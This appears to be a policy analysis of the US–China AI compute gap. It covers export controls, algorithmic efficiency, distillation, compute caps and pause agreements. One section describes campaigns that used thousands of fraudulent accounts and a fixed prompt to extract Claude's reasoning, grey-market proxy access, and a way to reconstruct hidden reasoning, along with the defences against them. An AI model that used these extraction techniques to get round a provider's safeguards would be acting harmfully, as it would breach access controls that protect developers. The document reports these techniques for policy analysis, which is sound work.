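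Companies have also told investors about the shortage. After the November rule on rented computing power, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage could get worse over the next two years and that it would train Qwen increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. A listed company has little reason to invent a delay that makes its AI business look weaker, although executives may like to blame Washington for slow products, and Alibaba gains if customers take T-Head seriously.

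The shortage affects some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither advantage, and they need new models to attract the investment they depend on. A national total of 4.6 million H100e could support one or two companies near the frontier or leave a dozen short of computing power, depending on how it is divided.

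Chinese firms have not always been short of chips. Many rushed to train their own models in 2023 and gave up in 2024, which left data centres without enough work, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. ChinaTalk's analysts expected the surplus to last until about the middle of 2025. Some of the supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were fakes or had chips that could not work together on one training run, so there was a surplus of poor capacity and a shortage of good clusters. In 2023 and 2024, a count of chips in China therefore overstated what its best developers could use.

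Tang Jie has since sounded more confident. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". A developer short of chips can still expect to catch up with a given model, because its rivals have already shown that the model is possible.

### Two policies for the next four years

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would affect the compute gap, which it defines as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms keep renting American chips but steers them towards large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, his administration and Congress stop unlicensed rentals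 and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The paper gives two estimates for 2030 under each policy, depending on how fast Chinese factories expand.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap between American and Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. The gap under the transactional policy is 7 times, so if American capacity is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40% less computing power that year. By 2030 they have about 70% less if domestic production grows slowly, and about 40% less if it grows fast.

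Enforcement therefore achieves most when Chinese chipmaking does badly, because Chinese firms then have few ways to replace the chips Washington blocks. If Chinese factories do well, the gap falls to 5 times even under strict enforcement, the same as under a lenient policy with weak factories. The gap over the next year or two depends largely on American policy, but by 2030 memory yields at CXMT and capacity at SMIC may matter as much. This makes controls on chipmaking equipment more important in the long run than their slow start suggests.

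The definition may understate the effect of enforcement. A chip that a Chinese firm rents in an American data centre could count in the ratio as both American capacity and capacity available to China. The transactional policy would put more Chinese work on these rented chips. American laboratories cannot use them at the same time, so their real advantage would be smaller than 7 times.

Widening the gap to 12 times would also take more than ending rentals. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that China would have 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Removing every rented chip would cut that total by about a third. Doubling the gap would mean halving the total, so Washington would have to stop another 1.6 million H100e, mostly smuggled chips and H200s. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips'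 locations, which could make smuggling harder, but chips already in China would keep running.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely take a muddled path between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either.

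## Better algorithms and copied models in place of computing power

Chinese laboratories make up for part of their chip shortage by using more efficient algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates are closer to threefold a year.

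If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10,000 H100s that need 390 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP could train an equally capable model in about 130 days a year later, and in 43 days the year after that. A developer's models can therefore keep improving even if a government stops every new shipment of chips. But better algorithms do little to improve the developer's position against a rival who can use them too. The FLOP used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency as well, the effective compute of those runs (the FLOP that the same result would have taken with the old methods) grows 15-fold a year, compared with threefold for a developer with a fixed stock of chips.

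### What DeepSeek changed, and what it cost

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 is the best-known case of a developer saving compute under the controls. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, the kind that sends each token to only a few of its parts. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion do any work on a given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the approximation that Cunningham applied to Meituan's LongCat, the run took

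6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on slightly more text than DeepSeek used for V3, and the same formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times V3's total. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored higher on most tests. Nearly all of the saving comes from V3 using only some of its parameters for each token, a technique that Google researchers had published years earlier. Pajot, in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo from the French think tank Ifri, calls DeepSeek's work more a significant optimisation of existing technology than a revolution.

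Other changes helped DeepSeek cope with weaker chips. To make up for the H800's slow links, the company's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. They did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which these chips process faster than 16-bit ones. They also compressed the record that the model keeps of earlier text, which reduces the memory needed to run it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 17 innovations in V3 and attributes five of them to DeepSeek. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

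DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours (about 57 days on 2,048 H800s) at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, American companies were spending tens of millions on their models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after the news spread.

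The $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the research computing for V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million, excluding salaries. The $5.6 million is also based on the price of renting chips. Buying 2,048 H800s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, without servers or a network.

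DeepSeek did save compute, but the headline price was misleading. Its training run needed fewer than 2% of the H800s that Chinese firms had bought legally, so only controls that kept out nearly all of those chips could have stopped it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. This fits with DeepSeek training one model on relatively few chips while Chinese companies describe a shortage of compute when they also have to serve customers and run experiments.

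American laboratories could copy what DeepSeek did. Pajot says US competitors worked hard to dissect its R1 model, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Chinese innovations spill over to American laboratories and that American innovations far outnumber them. It also says there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, since those with more can run more experiments.

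Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread between laboratories when researchers change jobs, gossip or rebuild a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A laboratory that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments its inventors needed, which helps developers short of chips most.

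### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a leader's abilities, not just its methods. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described it as prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another.

Distillation saves compute because the developer starts from another model's finished answers. American developers now teach models many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and adjusts itself according to which attempts succeed, so failed attempts use compute too. They devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on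 a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Chinese firms have also increasingly used American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, through some 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to a Brazilian press account, Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning.

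Anthropic counted and attributed these exchanges itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But two days before the September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert naming six Chinese firms. After the February report, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a writer who had visited most of China's leading laboratories, objected that people were blaming a whole country for what three companies did. The later allegations weaken that objection, but they don't show how much of each Chinese model came from copied answers.

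ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that, on past trends, the 16-fold American advantage in compute should by itself put American models about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold increase in compute. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

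A simple calculation supports the 13 months. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a laboratory with the same algorithms and a sixteenth of the compute should be about 12 months behind. The distillation estimate is weaker because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Followers also save money by buying training data and practice tasks a few months after the leaders, when prices are lower, and this may account for some of the 6.5 months.

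tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate the capabilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy. A water-skier behind a boat, in Hindustan Times' comparison, never overtakes it.

### Attempts to stop distillation

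American companies have treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists further steps since April: a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It objects that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. That is true of distilling one's own models or those whose owners allow it, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts.

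The technical measures have had the clearest effect so far. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90–99% less data. It also says it may give up 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

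These figures measure collection, and any effect on Chinese models will take months to appear. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

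Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability least, because much of the work remains visible. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the files Claude edits and the tests it runs are mostly on the developer's own machine, so anyone collecting data can see each step and run the code to check whether it works. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on this kind of work, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February report. CNAS (2026) raises the concern that each generation of copied models locks in gains for Chinese developers just as AI begins to speed up its own development. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

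### How much compute does a new idea need?

Distillation requires a leading developer's model to copy. A developer that wants to improve its own algorithms has to run experiments, and if those experiments need many chips, limiting chips also slows the search for better algorithms. To test whether they do, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

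Many of the experiments used very little computing power. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at 30% utilisation would complete in under five hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a transformer's central calculation, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or three days on the same chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they only rearranged the arithmetic, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

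Barnett then found that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The main weakness of this count is that it leaves out failed experiments and early trials, because papers report what worked. Barnett calls the figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Under a limit on total operations, every failure uses up part of the allowance. Under a limit of eight H100s, a team could run its failures one after another, but if nine ideas in ten fail, it would take about ten times as long to find the good one, and the purpose of a cap is to slow progress. However, researchers with fewer chips would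 probably run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner.

Several other omissions make the compute behind these innovations look small. Barnett counted the paper that introduced an idea but often not the later work that showed it worked at full scale. The sample has no innovations from closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments. It also excludes post-training, which used little compute in the models Barnett studied but now uses far more. Each innovation also counts equally, however much compute it saved, so the half that a cap would have blocked might include most of the gains.

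Barnett's own trend suggests that limited computing power will constrain algorithmic research more over time. Among innovations that needed more than negligible training, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about 13 years or 1,000 of them about 39 days. Large Chinese laboratories have far more than 1,000 H100s, but each has to test many ideas at once.

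### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR: the length of the software tasks, timed by how long people take, that an AI agent completes with 50% accuracy. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

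Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies training compute.
- β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ (lambda) how much extra experiments help. Both are positive.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms end up improving at λ/β times that rate. Suppose also that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a laboratory's research compute, R. The two equations then combine into

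growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If s is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The result depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress relies on compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by only 28%, and the horizon would double about every ten months. Both rates are illustrative, and the 3.5-fold figure is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress.

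A slowdown in compute growth delays a developer more over time than a single loss of chips. In this model, if a developer loses half its compute once but then keeps growing its compute fivefold a year, it falls about five months behind its old path. If growth halves instead, the delay gets longer every year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family uses the same algorithms at every size. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for the way Meta trained its larger models. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not consider this result decisive. The test supports only the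 first equation and does not show whether algorithms need experimental compute.

That second point is hard to settle from historical data, because compute, staff and spending at the leading laboratories all grew quickly together. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which researchers' labour contributes to algorithmic progress. In that version, a compute slowdown reduces progress less if a laboratory keeps hiring, and the uncertain elasticity estimates for compute and labour matter again.

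One forecast uses OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows around 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

Barnett's findings are compatible with this model. An innovation that took little compute to develop in 2017 may need more in 2028, and a rise in the compute needed for each new idea is roughly what a model with diminishing returns predicts. The disagreement is about how soon a restricted developer runs short of ideas it has enough compute to develop.

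Whitfill and colleagues' model might not hold if AI systems do research. Its main equations leave out labour, which rules out by assumption the case where better AI produces better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI, with no extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the figure since the arrival of coding agents is 9% and rising.

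More recently, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the rate of progress can double only if the growth rate of compute doubles too. If the growth rate of Anthropic's compute has not doubled, the model's forecast is already too slow for a laboratory with plenty of chips. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so a restricted laboratory would gain less from them.

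### When training stops but experiments continue

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions). He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

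*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay in pre-training while other research continues, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

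The reason is that algorithms keep improving in the meantime, and the next model can use the improvements when its training starts. Chips waiting for that run can also do other work. In the notation above, C pauses while E continues or grows, so the assumption of fixed shares no longer holds. A shortage of chips, by contrast, cuts C and E together. The two figures also measure different things. Six weeks may matter a lot to Anthropic's position against OpenAI but very little to the date when some company reaches a dangerous level of capability.

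Restricting the use of new models in research has a larger effect in the same forecasts. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

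Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has yet observed the effect of such a pause.

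### How far behind are Chinese models?

A gap quoted in months usually means how long ago the best American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on how much compute those developers will have. Both gaps change abruptly because companies release models only every few weeks or months.

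Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. 80,000 Hours gives a gap of six and a half months for late 2026. Researchers gave a range of three to six months in an October Hindustan Times report.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to close the gap in July. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of programming that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking, at 40% lower cost. But users vote for pleasing answers as well as difficult ones, and a lead in one kind of coding is weak evidence about other kinds.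 Some harder tests also provide limited evidence. CAISI estimated K3's ability at cyberattacks from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

By November the gap looked wider again. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newer version of Moonshot's model. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. The rule on rented computing power was days old, so it cannot explain those scores.

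Most of these comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the American lead by about two months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. While a model is kept internal, Chinese developers can't distil it or see how far behind it they are.

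## Whether limits must be tightened over time

Algorithmic progress lets a developer train better models every year on the same chips, so a limit that holds a developer back today may not do so later. Chips, demand and ordinary computers change too. Most of these changes weaken a fixed limit, but improvements in the best chips can make it stricter without any new rule.

### Four forces on a fixed limit

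A fixed limit on chip quality gets stricter as unrestricted chips improve. Nvidia's H20 has about a sixth of the total processing performance (TPP) of the H100, but only a seventeenth of that of the newer Blackwell chips in a GB200 rack, which have a TPP of about 40,000 each. If unrestricted chips deliver 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year and the permitted ones don't get cheaper, after three years a restricted buyer pays 3.4 times what others pay for the same computing power. That suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but the rival can still buy more of the permitted chips every year or make its own. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute gap narrows by 2030 if Chinese chip output grows fast.

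A cap on training runs weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a government bans runs above 10^26 FLOP because it fears what a model trained with that much compute could do. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer can train an equally capable model with

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

and the government has to lower the cap to that figure to block the same model. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the cap has to fall to 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need 390 days for the original run, while 100 H100s could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in 39 days. A limit meant to preserve a lead suffers less from this, because the leader can usually apply the same improvements to more chips.

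Growing demand for compute raises the reward for evading a limit on it. In the production function for AI research, the shadow price of compute, measured in units of labour, is proportional to the ratio of labour to compute raised to the power 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If a laboratory doubles its research staff while a limit holds its compute fixed, the shadow price rises 1.3-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, twofold at 1 and fourfold at 0.5. Fines and inspections that only just deterred smugglers before will be too weak, so the government has to spend more on enforcement even if it never changes the limit.

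Ordinary hardware eventually passes any fixed threshold, so a government that never raises its threshold will end up having to license ordinary office computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At that rate, a machine 100 times as fast as today's ordinary one will sell for the same price in about 11 years. Algorithms also improve threefold a year, and together the two trends cut the cost of reaching a given capability 4.5-fold a year. A 10^26 FLOP training run costs $140 million to $280 million in rented H100s today, but after five years, matching its capability would cost about $75,000 to $150,000.

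### How fast the compute requirement falls

How quickly a cap should be lowered depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Until recently, most people assumed about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three separate sources, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, put it at about three- to fourfold a year. Tadepalli cites a figure of 3.2, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

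Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the earlier studies, several of them by Ho and colleagues, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives calculations of 16- to 60-fold a year and an overall guess of 20-fold. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The last column of the table shows how far a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall after three years.

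| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli, from prices | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

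Epoch AI's range alone would put the cap anywhere from 8 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator lowers the cap threefold a year when it should fall tenfold, the cap will be about 37 times too high after three years.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The older figure of three covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, before developers put much compute into teaching models to reason. MIRI looked at 2023 to 2025 and included the gains from post-training. It also measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, rather than how much algorithmic progress improves the best models. A developer catching up can learn from the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

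The data are also thin, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. MIRI grouped models by their score on a general test index and drew a line through those that reached each score with the least compute. The estimated annual improvement was 2.1 times at one score level and 30,000 times at another. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which implies a 244 million-fold improvement a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that newer models are trained for the tests and use more compute when answering, so their training compute understates the total compute their answers require. Yet the same critic predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall nearly 13-fold within a year.

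Statistical assumptions add more uncertainty. Some models assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. This is false, and Epoch AI acknowledges that correcting it could lower one of its estimates by up to a factor of nine.

The main uncertainty about a cap is whether past efficiency gains would continue under it. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, a modern transformer's advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly because of two changes that help more at larger scales. If that pattern holds generally, much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, and a cap would remove some of it. However, the experiments were tiny, and the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

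How quickly a cap should be lowered therefore depends on when it starts. If governments impose it before anyone has trained a dangerous model, nobody has a stronger model to copy and nobody can run larger experiments, so the slower estimates seem more suitable. If stronger models already exist, developers can distil from them, and the catch-up rates of 10 to 20 are a better guide. Laboratories had already trained models above 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so if governments now set a cap below that level, developers would already have stronger models to distil from.

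### Caps on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would cover runs the size of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

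Regulators can enforce such a cap only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 24 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP and nearly seven years for one of 10^24. The two limits work well together at the start because the largest unmonitored cluster can do the freely permitted runs but not the banned ones.

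A limit that works today will become too loose if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also has to shrink threefold each year. Starting from 16 chips, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years. The table estimates how long until an unmonitored owner could train a dangerous model in one year of computing, depending on how much compute that model would need today. The graphics card in the table has a TPP just under 4,800, the most that the American workstation exemption allows.

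| Compute a dangerous model needs today | Hardware | Years until feasible, efficiency tripling | Years until feasible, efficiency up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | one graphics card | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16 H100s | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 10^27 FLOP | one graphics card | 11.6 | 5.5 |

These figures leave out improvements in graphics cards, which would shorten the times, and the difficulty of fitting a large model into little memory, which would lengthen them. Scher and colleagues say they set the cap so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

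The proposal would also ban some research, including work on better general-purpose algorithms, because capabilities could still rise through better algorithms if only compute were capped. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress, and cautions that another such jump might come with little warning. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved runs use only known methods.

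The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because ideas have no supply chain that governments can track. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that some ban of this kind is necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. The ban would become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Governments would then have to monitor what models are doing as well as what developers are training.

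According to Barnett, compute limits fail once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A cap could fail earlier if developers learn to train one model across many small sites that each stay below the limit. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but skilled evaders might disguise their traffic.

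A dangerous model is even harder to control once it exists. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and its weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) may fit in about a terabyte. Barnett argues that a developer could never prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. A cap therefore has to be in place before the model it is meant to prevent, but regulators cannot reliably tell when such a model is near. Barnett concludes that they should act early. That is reasonable if the harm is irreversible, but regulators may then impose large costs because of a danger they cannot measure.

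Other proposals try to make the limit easier to adjust or enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If progress is tenfold a year, a threshold that was right when set would be ten times too high by the next annual meeting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use control of the supply chain or mechanisms in the hardware to stop training runs beyond a critical size.

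*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count operations inside a chip, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 420- to 6,600-fold over those five and a half to eight years. Governments that want meters would have to start work on them well before they need a cap.

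### Why a pause gets harder to police

A treaty may weaken as countries keep building data centres, even if no one improves any algorithm. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which agree to stop advancing AI. Either might cheat in secret, so each needs enough time to notice and respond. The follower would need 12 months, twice its initial lag, to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of them left to use as the gap closes.

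In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that cheats two years into the pause would therefore catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though neither country's AI has changed. The less time a cheater needs to catch up, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. With Gan's figures, the cost of monitoring exceeds its benefit once catching up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

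Gan wrote partly in response to a proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is more than three times as long as the basic example allows. The example's figures in months are illustrative, because the model assumes each country's payoffs and a follower that gets 81% of its early progress from the leader. The mechanism still seems sound, and it suggests combining a cap on training runs with an agreement to stop adding chips. A secret programme would then have no more hardware after two years than on the first day, and the response time would shrink much less.

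### Reasons to raise a threshold or loosen controls

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) covers thresholds that trigger duties to report and test a model, not bans. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms are a reason to lower such thresholds, but they also give several reasons to raise them. Regulators may learn that models above the threshold pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies and universities cross a fixed threshold, which burdens them and spreads the regulator's staff over more models. Society may also get better at dealing with attacks and failures.

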